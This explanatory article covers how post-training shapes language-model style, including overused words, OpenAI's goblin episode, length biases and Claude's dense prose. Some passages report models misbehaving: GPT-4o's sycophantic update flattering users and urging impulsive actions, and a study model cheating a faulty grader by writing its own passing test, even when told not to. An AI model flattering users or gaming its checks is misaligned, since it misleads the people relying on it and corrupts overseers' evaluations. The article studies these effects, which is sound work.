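The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.096 multiplies the preferred version's odds over the other by about 2.6. With β at 0.02, the factor is about 120. A bias too weak for any single rater to notice could therefore become a conspicuous habit if the penalty was weak enough. Real training doesn't reach this solution exactly, and the 0.096 belongs to a whole abstract with several favoured words, so the effect on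 each word would be smaller.

One result of the experiment fits this account poorly. When the wordier version in a pair contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that "nuanced" had begun to stand out, as "delve" had before it. They had already removed "delve" and 20 other notorious words from the test for that reason, so the experiment didn't test the theory's best-known example.

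Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts. They again linked overused words, this time including "additionally" and "strategy", to preference training. But their tuned models had been through both SFT and preference training, so comparing them with base models can't separate the effects of the two stages. Some of the words could have come from the example answers in SFT.

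### A study that found no effect

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) disputes that post-training contributes at all to the gap between model and human writing. The study counted 24 features, such as bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "in conclusion", in the output of 13 models and compared their frequencies with those in a large sample of mostly human text. The models used numbered lists at about 19 times the sample's rate on average and semicolons at about 3% of it. The difference between base and tuned models was not statistically significant in the four pairs tested.

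The average ratio rose by 1,194%, 174% and 138% in three pairs and fell by 14% in the fourth. The test couldn't distinguish even the thirteenfold rise from chance, so its result is weak evidence of no difference.

The thirteenfold rise is itself doubtful. It comes from a small OLMo model that used headings at 2,097 times the rate in its reference text, and headings alone account for more than four-fifths of the model's average. The reference text was a sample of Dolma, OLMo's training text, in which headings were extremely rare. They were about 800 times as common in the Pile, the collection used as the reference for most of the other models. Compared with the Pile, the same OLMo output would have had about 2.6 times the normal number of headings. Ratios that depend this much on the choice of human text are weak evidence of how strange a model is.

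Mahapatra's explanation, which is more useful than the test, is that people mostly ask assistants to explain things, and explanatory documents have more headings and lists than the web as a whole. A model could imitate explanatory writing perfectly and still look odd beside an average of novels, forum posts and news. Starting a list also makes more list items likely, which adds to the difference. All 15 of Mahapatra's prompts asked for explanation or analysis, so this could account for much of what the study found. It can't account for the results of Reinhart and colleagues or of Anand and colleagues, because they compared each model with a person continuing the same text.

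Mahapatra also tried to fix the problem during pretraining, by rewarding small models for spreading their probability more widely. The strongest version brought the average feature ratio to 0.78, where 1 is the human level. But it also made the model far worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) from 48 to 787. The average ratio can also be near 1 when some features are much too common and others are much too rare.

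Other results show that post-training doesn't push every habit in the same direction. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,200 words and the tuned version used none. Four dashes are a very small sample, but formatting marks also fell, from 28 to 5. In Mahapatra's data, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" more than any other model, at 178 times the reference rate. It may have learned the phrase from earlier chatbots' text on the web. If so, base models no longer reflect only human writing, and comparing one with its tuned version would understate the total effect of post-training on language models.

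Comparisons between base and tuned models can also mislead if they ignore what each model tends to produce in general. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how much a reply repeats the grammar of the text it responds to. In all eight model pairs, the tuned version repeated more than the base version, and every tuned model repeated more than people did. But the tuned models' replies also contained more of the relevant grammatical structures, so they overlapped more even with unrelated texts. With the amount of structure held constant, the base models were more likely to reuse the grammar of the text they were responding to.

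### Do readers just see too much of it?

The style of chat models may not be very unusual. Only regular readers notice when a columnist overuses a phrase, but a popular chatbot writes for hundreds of millions of people. Even if it used a phrase no more often than an ordinary writer does, readers would soon tire of the phrase and start to see it everywhere.

Readers tiring of chatbot prose doesn't fully explain its oddness, which also appears when researchers count words in matched passages. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate when continuing the same texts. A simple classifier could also tell tuned models' text from human text much more easily than it could base models' text. The human texts in several of these studies predate ChatGPT, so those results don't depend on whether people have since changed how they write.

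The objection does better with some of the most notorious habits. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, studied the pattern "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", in which a writer denies one description to put a grander one in its place. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself in this way, and Cicero did it too. Boggia counted this pattern and close relatives such as "not X, but Y" in human texts and in the output of three Claude models:

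| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Claude models, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

This is a modest excess for a construction that many readers treat as proof of AI authorship. Only two differences reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models used the pattern more than people did in speeches (p = 0.03) and less in informal answers (p = 0.05). Neither difference is significant after correcting for the seven tests, which would require a p-value of about 0.007. The human speeches and essays were also mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when formal English was different.

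The difference may be larger than these counts show, however. In a check on Italian text, 82% of the passages that Boggia's detector flagged in model writing were real examples of the pattern, but only 17% of those it flagged in human writing were. The rest were ordinary uses of words like "but". If the English detector has the same weakness, the human figures are too high. In Italian, the models used the pattern 57 times per 10,000 words in essays, compared with about 12 in the work of the eighteenth-century writer Cesare Beccaria. Asking the models to avoid it lowered their rate to 17. Boggia attributes the habit to promotional text on the web and preference training, but had no base models to test either idea.

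Em dashes also have a reputation for being overused by chat models, but the models in Mahapatra's study used them on average at only 18% of the reference rate. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 129% of the reference. These are older models, and newer ones may differ, but the results suggest that readers' impressions are not a reliable way to tell which features models overuse.

Exposure can also change what people like. The raters who turned against "nuanced" were choosing between two short abstracts. A single use of the word can't have been tiresome, but they may have recognised it from elsewhere. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, notes reports that some writers now avoid words that look like signs of AI. This will make those words more distinctive of models, even if the models don't change.

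The studies don't answer one version of the objection, because nearly all of them compare a single model with the average of many people, and individual writers also differ from that average. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites earlier work on news writing in which human authors differed more from one another than from any of the base models tested. A fairer comparison would test whether a tuned model is further from the average than one person with strong habits. None of the studies made this comparison, but GPT-4o's use of "tapestry" suggests that the model might be further. The word appeared in 23% of the passages GPT-4o wrote to continue podcasts, news stories, academic papers and scripts, and it is hard to imagine a person using it that often.

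## How can one faulty reward change the way a model talks everywhere?

Finding out which reward made a word more common requires access to the training run, because comparing the base and tuned models doesn't show this. Companies seldom publish what they find in their training runs, but OpenAI did in April 2026, when it explained how ChatGPT had come to talk about goblins.

### The search for the goblins

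After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include both words. "Goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers than before the launch, and "gremlin" was 52% more common. Both words were still rare, and OpenAI saw no cause for alarm.

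GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase a few months later. This time OpenAI found most of the mentions of goblins in conversations with users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Each personality has its own system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before the conversation begins. The Nerdy prompt described a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

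Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. In 100,000 responses with 1,000 goblins among them, 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 667 goblins and the other 97,500 responses would contain 333. Per response, Nerdy therefore produced about 78 times as many as everything else:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

A playful prompt explains some of this. But mentions of goblins were also increasing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

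Comparing answers to the same task rules out topic as the explanation, since some topics might produce both more goblins and higher scores. The 76.2% measures how widespread the preference was, not how strong. Answers that mention goblins are probably playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than goblins themselves.

Even a weak preference could have been enough. Suppose 16 answers to a prompt get the same score, except that the four that mention a goblin get an extra 0.05. The average is then 0.0125 above the common score and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so the rule DeepSeek used for R1-Zero gives each goblin answer a weight of about +1.7. That is as much as a right answer got in the earlier example, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the difference. Real answers also differ in other ways, which would weaken the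 effect. OpenAI has not said which rule it uses.

OpenAI then tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which is compatible with the 78-fold gap. If one rate goes from 10 to 40 per thousand answers and another from 0.1 to 0.4, both have quadrupled and the first is still 100 times the second.

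In ChatGPT use, the habit spread less evenly across personalities. OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 shows that goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. This doesn't conflict with the training test, because the chart compares two released models, while the test followed one model as it learned. Still, the habit mostly spread to personalities with a similar tone, and a businesslike prompt seems to have been enough to suppress it.

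Outsiders could easily miss the habit. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post from just before OpenAI's account, reports two small tests. Five models were asked what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, and only two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 was asked ten times for a creature beginning with G and answered "giraffe" every time. The post treats these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause and suggests that the models' coding persona may have been responsible. But a habit that shows up in one answer in 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 answers, and a one-word reply leaves no room for a metaphor.

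### Why the reward leaked

The model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every personality, and only the text placed before the conversation differs. So a training step that makes the model more likely to mention goblins after the Nerdy prompt also changes the weights it uses without that prompt.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula for this effect:

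$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \mathrm{Cov}_{y'}\Big[\,r(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\Big]$$

The left side is how fast training raises the log probability of answer y to prompt x. The right side adds up contributions from all N training prompts. For each training prompt x′, r is the reward for an answer y′ that the model might write. K measures how much a step that makes y′ more likely after x′ also makes y more likely after x. The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with high rewards tend to have high K. If each prompt had its own weights, K would be zero between different prompts, and a reward on one prompt couldn't change the model's answers to another.

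Training on the Nerdy prompts makes goblins more likely in answers to ordinary questions if the Nerdy reward favours goblins and the model uses some of the same machinery to produce them in both settings. Training on ordinary prompts could cancel this out, but only if their rewards penalised goblins. An automatic check of a mathematical answer gives the same score with or without a goblin, so it has roughly no effect either way.

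Li and colleagues tested the formula on a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. Their checker accepted the right answer to each problem and one particular wrong answer. At the start, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, RL reduced this share to 2.5%, because the checker rejected that answer on the 63 other problems and training on them made it less likely. When all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. At a higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer hardly affected the result.

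In that experiment, a mistake accepted on only one problem disappeared because the other problems penalised it. Nerdy was also a narrow condition, at least in use, but mentions of goblins spread anyway. This suggests that the rewards for ordinary conversation did little to discourage them.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied goblins directly, though with SFT instead of RL. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models on answers that mentioned goblins, using one system prompt at a time, and then tested them under both that prompt and others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under the others. After training under more distinctive personas, the rates were about 64% and 0.4%. The researchers argue that the model's ordinary assistant manner underlies all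 its personas, so a change to that manner spreads, while a change to an unusual persona mostly stays within it.

This complicates OpenAI's account, because one of the personas used the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. Training on that persona produced goblins mostly under its own prompt, at a rate about 62 percentage points higher than elsewhere. The habit spread much more when the model had already learned about goblins with no system prompt. That first stage alone produced goblins in 46% of answers under other prompts, and persona training raised this to 68%. So the effect of rewarding Nerdy answers might have stayed mostly within the Nerdy persona if goblins had not also entered the model's ordinary training data.

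A further test by Zhao, Wu and colleagues supports the idea that habits spread to other contexts when nothing penalises them there. They trained the Qwen model under the "helpful assistant" prompt again, but added a KL penalty for changing its answers when there was no system prompt. The goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61%.

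Behavior learned through RL can carry over to other prompts even more completely than this. In the same study, a model trained under a programmer prompt learned to cheat a faulty grader by writing its own test function, which passed automatically. It cheated in 50% of its responses under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt that instructed it not to exploit the grader.

A model can also pick up a style along with an ability. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought, and a non-thinking mode that skips it. Both use the same weights, and a few tokens in the prompt switch between them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, applied RL only in non-thinking mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also became nearly three times as long, and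 phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer, as if the model were in thinking mode.

When the researchers tripled the size of the weight change without further training, the model began writing the marker that ends a chain of thought in about half its answers, although it had never opened one. They also reset the small part of the trained model's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes to the original model's values, which removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. This style, unlike the goblins, came from the same source as much of the improvement in problem solving, so suppressing it at that source would also make the model less capable.

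Developers also rely on this kind of transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's RL data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model trained on the usual data with the same compute, the new one did better on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. A similarly small share of the training could presumably also make a model bring up goblins in all kinds of conversations.

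### How the next model inherited the habit

Shared weights can spread a tic within one model, and OpenAI describes a loop that spreads it further. Playful answers earn reward, and some of them mention goblins, so goblins become more common in the model's rollouts. Developers then use rollouts as SFT examples, and the model learns to imitate the goblin references in them. In a 2025 description of its training, OpenAI confirms that its SFT examples come from existing models as well as people.

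Imitation alone should only preserve the rate at which answers mention goblins, so the growth comes from repeating the reward. Suppose RL triples the rate from one answer in 1,000 to three, and a random sample of those answers becomes SFT data. The next model starts at about three in 1,000, and another round of the same RL raises that to about nine. The KL penalty won't undo the first increase, because it penalizes divergence from the starting model, which now mentions goblins at the higher rate.

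OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins dropped. This could have happened without any change to the model. If former Nerdy users switched to the other personalities and saw goblins mentioned at the usual rate for those personalities, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words.

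These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its SFT data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". Users spotted it soon after GPT-5.5's release, and the attention apparently led OpenAI to publish its explanation, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the weights, and OpenAI also published a command that switches the instruction off.

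Few other tics have such a detailed history, but all the evidence comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't inspect the reward or the training data. The company has not described the most decisive test, which would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and see whether the goblins still appeared. Its account also starts with goblins already present, and they may have come from programmers' folklore. A commenter on *Goblin mode 24 hours later* quotes an old Unix manual in which a gnome "deep in the system" gathers what the user types.

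The case is good evidence that one reward caused most of the growth in one family of words. Other tics, such as "delve", may have several causes. The goblin reward was for personality, not mathematics or code, so removing it should do little harm to the model's abilities, although OpenAI has not published test scores from before and after.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, a change in rewards had altered ChatGPT's manner much faster. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

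The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. It also brought in newer data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small change in the weight of a reward can reverse which answer wins. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer one point more than a flattering one, while user feedback gives the flattering one three points more. If the main reward counts for 90% and feedback for 10%, the frank answer leads by 0.6 points, so the feedback does no harm. At 70% and 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and RL starts to push the model toward flattery.

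OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they measured the same thing as the new reward. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test, and the users who tried this one seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

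By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

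OpenAI could undo the flattery in a day because it still had a recent version of the model that didn't flatter. Goblins had built up over several releases and were in the data for the next one, so OpenAI had no equally good version to go back to. The cause of the flattery is also less certain than the cause of the goblins. OpenAI named several changes that may have combined, and it published nothing like the goblin audit, which compared answers to the same task under a single reward.

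### Longer answers

Reward models also tend to prefer longer answers, and this bias can affect almost every prompt from the start, without having to spread from one condition to another. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the mistake that was accepted on every problem was the hardest to remove because it was never penalized. A preference for length that runs through most of a model's training should persist for the same reason, unless developers add a length penalty.

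The bias toward long answers can persist even when developers replace a general impression of quality with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten criteria. A 900-word answer that meets nine of them outscores a 200-word answer that meets eight, no matter how much of the longer answer is padding. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "verbosity exploitation" for long answers with little substance that earn reward by seeming complete.

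Judges can overlook repetition as well. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares a small Qwen model before and after two kinds of RL, using a score for repeated phrases. One rubric-based reward raised the score from 11.51 to 13.58. It also left stray symbols in the model's stories. In one story, the words "had covered small-town oddities for", describing a reporter, are followed by a string of punctuation marks. A different method, which had the judge compare answers in pairs and changed the criteria during training, brought the score down to 7.52, below its starting value.

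## Why did models trained for code and mathematics begin to write dense prose?

In 2026, programmers complained that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, packed so much into each sentence that people had to read its replies twice. This is nearly the opposite of the padding that a bias toward long answers should produce.

Claude's best-known tic used to be a simpler one, the phrase "You're absolutely right!" *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) traces it to a July 2025 bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code had asked whether to delete some code, and when the user typed "Yes please", it replied with that phrase. Training on people's approval could easily produce such a reflex. Jadhav argues that such phrases come from training and disappear when the next model arrives.

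The dense style has been harder to remove. Clark and colleagues found signs of it in four Claude models and in models from OpenAI and two Chinese companies, so an accident in one training run can't be the whole explanation.

### What Claudish looks like

Most Claudish is grammatical English. It is hard to read because unusual choices come one after another, as in these examples:

| Claudish | Plain English |
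|---|---|
| "load-bearing" | other things depend on it |
| "gated on" | can't go ahead until |
| "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | I ran each test on the old code and checked that it failed |
| "a horror movie soundtrack generator in your skull" | your mind keeps making up horror-film music |
| "The files argue back, the talk doesn't." | Files can show that a claim is wrong, and conversation can't |
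| "A green suite vouches for the paths it took" | Passing tests are evidence only about the code they ran |

"Load-bearing" normally describes a wall that holds up a building, and programmers call a failing test red and a passing one green. In the University of Waterloo interview, Yuntian Deng, who built the Claudish translator, says that many of the words already existed in various technical fields but were unfamiliar to him. Claude can use precise terms from many fields at once, and no single reader is likely to know them all. Some readers are adapting, as Deng has caught himself calling things "byte-identical".

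The soundtrack example has four nouns in a row, and the reader has to work out which belongs with which. "Calendar it", mentioned earlier, turns a noun into a verb.

The last two examples treat lifeless things as if they could act. English often does this, as when a door refuses to open, but Claudish does it constantly, by turning a fixed relation between two things into something that one of them does. A passing test is evidence about the code it ran, so the test "vouches". A file may contradict what someone said, so it "argues". Claude Fable 5 has written that "the disk will not lie to you", meaning that the saved files are more up to date than the prompt.

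One such phrase is easy to decode, but in a long project the reader may meet dozens and has to work out what relation each one stands for. The metaphor also implies things that aren't true. "The disk will not lie" suggests that something else might lie, when the only problem is that the prompt is out of date.

Users also complain that Claude leaves out context. When it revises a report, the new version may open by correcting figures the reader never saw, before explaining what the figures are about. That makes sense only to someone who followed the work, as Claude did.

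### Counting what slows readers down

Clark and colleagues checked these impressions by counting seven features that earlier research had linked to difficult reading. Two of them measure unusual wording. One is how often a model puts two words together that never occur side by side in a large sample of text. The other is how badly a simple statistical model predicts each word from the two before it, which matters because people read unpredictable words more slowly.

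Another feature is the distance between words that belong together grammatically. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that a guitar "sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords". Eight words separate "guitar" from "teaches", so the reader has to keep the guitar in mind until the verb. Longer sentences tend to have longer distances, so the researchers adjusted for sentence length.

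The other four are stacks of three or more nouns, verbs made from nouns, relative clauses without "that" ("the job you hate"), and verbs that normally need a living subject used with a lifeless one ("this asymmetry bites"). These often save words, as when "bites" replaces "causes an issue".

The study covered 14 models in three settings. Twelve of them chatted about ten everyday topics, such as whether to learn the guitar at 40, with another Claude model playing the human. Nine stronger models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, also looked for bugs in five public software projects and answered questions from the supposed owner. All 14 wrote essays on seven school assignments, ten essays each.

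Clark and colleagues compared the models' writing with film and television subtitles for chat, posts from the Stack Exchange question sites for coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students. All nine stronger models used more rare word pairs than the human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. In conversation, most also put related words farther apart, stacked more nouns and used more relative clauses without "that".

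These comparisons have gaps. The researchers used the subtitles and the Stack Exchange posts to decide which word pairs were rare, so they couldn't also use them to measure how rare people's own pairs are. They also didn't count noun-verbs or lifeless subjects in those two collections. The human comparison for unusual wording and lifeless subjects therefore comes from the essays, and a professional writer would probably also use more rare word pairs than a teenager. Subtitles are also a poor comparison for a chatbot's explanation of a subject like mortgages.

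The researchers' other test, translating sentences into Japanese and back, needs no matching human text. After translation, text from nearly all of the nine stronger models lost rare word pairs in every setting, and it mostly lost nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects too. Relative clauses without "that" became less common and those with "that" became more common, so the models had been leaving out an optional word.

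Translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so we would expect even good human prose to lose something. The differences between models are more informative. Prose from the two Llama models changed little or not at all, while prose from the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B changed as much as the frontier models' prose did. Olmo is far smaller and weaker than the frontier models, so a model evidently doesn't need to be highly capable to write like this.

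The changes were smaller in essays than in chat and coding. Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compression, which would affect essays less because an essay answers a single prompt. The training text also contains many essays, which may keep a model closer to ordinary wording when it writes one.

They collected Opus 5.5's text using the same procedure, about two weeks after the other strong models' text. The 21 comparisons with Opus 5 mentioned earlier cover the seven features in each of the three settings. With only ten chats and five coding sessions per model, many of the individual differences are uncertain, but 19 of the 21 would rarely fall on the same side by chance.

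The study counted features that have slowed readers in other experiments. It did not time anyone reading Claude's prose, so it doesn't show how much harder the prose is to read or whether regular users get used to it.

### How a small charge for length becomes a rule

To test their idea that training for mathematics and code pushes models to pack in information, Clark and colleagues used RL on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a penalty for every token it wrote. They couldn't retrain a frontier model.

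The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Given the event "mail", with "he" as the sender, "the kids" as the recipients and "a book" as the thing sent, it could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both are correct, and the first is one token shorter. The training used four pairs of constructions, including this one. Two others had an optional "that", as in "knew (that) the answer was wrong". The fourth was a control in which both versions were the same length.

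The reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\,f(y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here c is 1 if the sentence describes the event correctly and 0 if not, and f is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 if not. |y| is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. With λ at 0.01, a correct seven-token sentence receives a reward of 0.93, and a correct eight-token sentence receives 0.92.

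A reward difference of 0.01 for length can affect training even when being correct earns a full point, because RL compares answers to the same prompt with one another. Suppose the model writes 16 correct sentences, eight short and eight long. Their average reward lies halfway between the rewards for short and long sentences, so each short sentence gets a weight of +0.005 and each long one −0.005. Correctness adds nothing to these weights because every sentence is correct. As the model masters the task, length becomes the only remaining source of differences in reward, and the shorter sentences always score higher.

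Training keeps favoring the short version even after it becomes common. If 15 of the 16 sentences are short, the one long sentence gets a weight of about −0.009, so training makes its wording even rarer. This stops only when the long version has practically disappeared from the rollouts.

The KL penalty, weighted by β, can stop this earlier. Clark and colleagues apply the best solution to the standard objective, given earlier. If two correct sentences differ by Δ tokens, then

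$$\log \frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(l)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

where s is the short sentence and l is the long one. The last term is the effect of the charge. The researchers tried β at 0.04 and λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. For a model that begins with no preference and can save one token, the formula gives the short version 56%, 68% and 92% of the probability respectively. With β at zero, the last term has no finite value, and only the length of training limits the shift.

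The experiments followed this pattern. With the KL penalty, the share of short versions rose gradually as the length penalty increased. Without the KL penalty, every run with any length penalty ended up almost always choosing the short version. For both constructions with an optional "that", the model left it out more than 98% of the time, even at the lowest length penalty.

People are more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which spreads the information out for the listener. A model that always drops the word no longer makes this adjustment, though each of its sentences is still good English.

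Models can also come to prefer short wording without a length penalty. In runs with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the final preference for the short version ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Presumably one wording happened to appear in more of the correct answers early on and training then reinforced it, as it did with the quotation marks in the small mathematics models. RL without a KL penalty can therefore produce a rigid habit by chance. When a length penalty was added, every run came to favor the short version.

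Real training may exaggerate small differences even more. Clark and colleagues deliberately did not divide the weights by their standard deviation. DeepSeek's rule does, so the short sentences in the example would get +1 and the long ones −1, and a one-token saving would count as much as a correct answer.

### How far the habit spread

The researchers also tested the trained models on constructions that were not in the training. The preference carried over to other uses of an optional "that", as in "was sure (that) the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so (that) we could follow along".

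The shift toward shorter wording carried over much less to other kinds of constructions. Of the four the researchers tried, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" changed with the length penalty, and only without the KL penalty. The model already nearly always preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies", so that pair had little room to change. The model did not become more likely to choose "to catch the train" over "in order to catch the train", or active sentences over passive ones. The shorter forms in these last two pairs usually save two tokens, twice as much as in any training pair, so a model that had learned a general rule of brevity should have shifted toward them first.

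The experiment shows that penalising length can change a model's grammar and that the change can spread to closely related constructions. It doesn't show that the penalty leads to metaphors such as "load-bearing" or tests that "vouch", because the training contained no mathematics or code and the test constructions included no metaphors or technical terms. A much larger model trained for longer on many tasks might generalise further, but that is a guess.

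### Does this training really reward brevity?

*AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (The Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) describes frontier models as increasingly trained "to be right and brief". The experiment shows the effect of penalizing length, but it can't show that Anthropic or OpenAI did so.

Rewarding correct answers does not by itself encourage brevity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received no reward for being short, and its reasoning grew much longer as it improved. The pressure to be brief has to come from elsewhere, such as a penalty like λ that developers can add to save computing costs. A limit on the length of a rollout also works as a penalty, because a model that reaches the limit before answering gets no reward. Clark and colleagues point to the limited context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Yang's comparison of released RL models, described earlier,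 partly supports this, since some of their gain came from finishing within the limit.

But a limit of this kind matters most for long working text. Dropping "that" from a three-sentence reply would rarely decide whether a rollout fits. If the limit is the cause, the habit must start in the private reasoning and then spread to the reply. A style can spread this way, as when some Qwen3 models began writing "wait" outside their thinking mode, but nobody has shown that Claudish did.

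Some details of Clark and colleagues' own coding sessions also fit the length account poorly. They ended a session early if the model's replies to the user reached about 8,000 tokens. This happened in three of the 45 sessions, all with Opus 5. So the model that wrote denser sentences than its successor also wrote the longest replies.

Opus 5.5, whose prose was less dense, seems to have used far fewer tokens. Its five coding sessions cost $12.35, compared with $53.53 for Opus 5, though its price per token was only 20% lower. The cost is a rough measure because it also covers reasoning, program output and rereading of earlier text. Still, a model can evidently do the same job with fewer tokens while writing more plainly.

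Some features of Claudish do not save space. Fable 5's phrase "tasks wearing a question's clothes" is longer than "tasks phrased as questions". The remark about the green suite continues with "a suite that has bitten you vouches for its teeth", which a penalty on length would not produce. Length pressure is a good explanation for missing words and perhaps for stacked nouns, but it does not explain the metaphors.

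### Training to write for other models

The day after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, one of its engineers explained why Opus 4.6 had been the last Claude model to write well, according to a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* ("Anthropic engineer explains why Claude's writing got worse", 2026). The engineer, Jackson Kernion, works on fine-tuning Claude.

Kernion gave two reasons. Anthropic had put more effort into mathematics and code in the later models. It had also trained them heavily in writing technical explanations for other AI models, which Kernion considered the main cause of Claudish. The models learned to write in ways that work for language models rather than people. Kernion compared them to autistic people who talk only with one another and develop a way of speaking that works well within the group but is hard for outsiders to follow.

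IT之家 doesn't describe how Anthropic scored these explanations. One simple arrangement would be to have a model explain a bug, give the explanation to a second model, and reward the first if the second fixes the bug. Suppose the first model calls the fault "the gate issue", a name it has used only once, 3,000 words earlier. The second model can still find the earlier mention, so the explanation works and earns the full reward. A sentence reminding the reader what the gate issue was wouldn't raise the score, even though a human programmer would need it.

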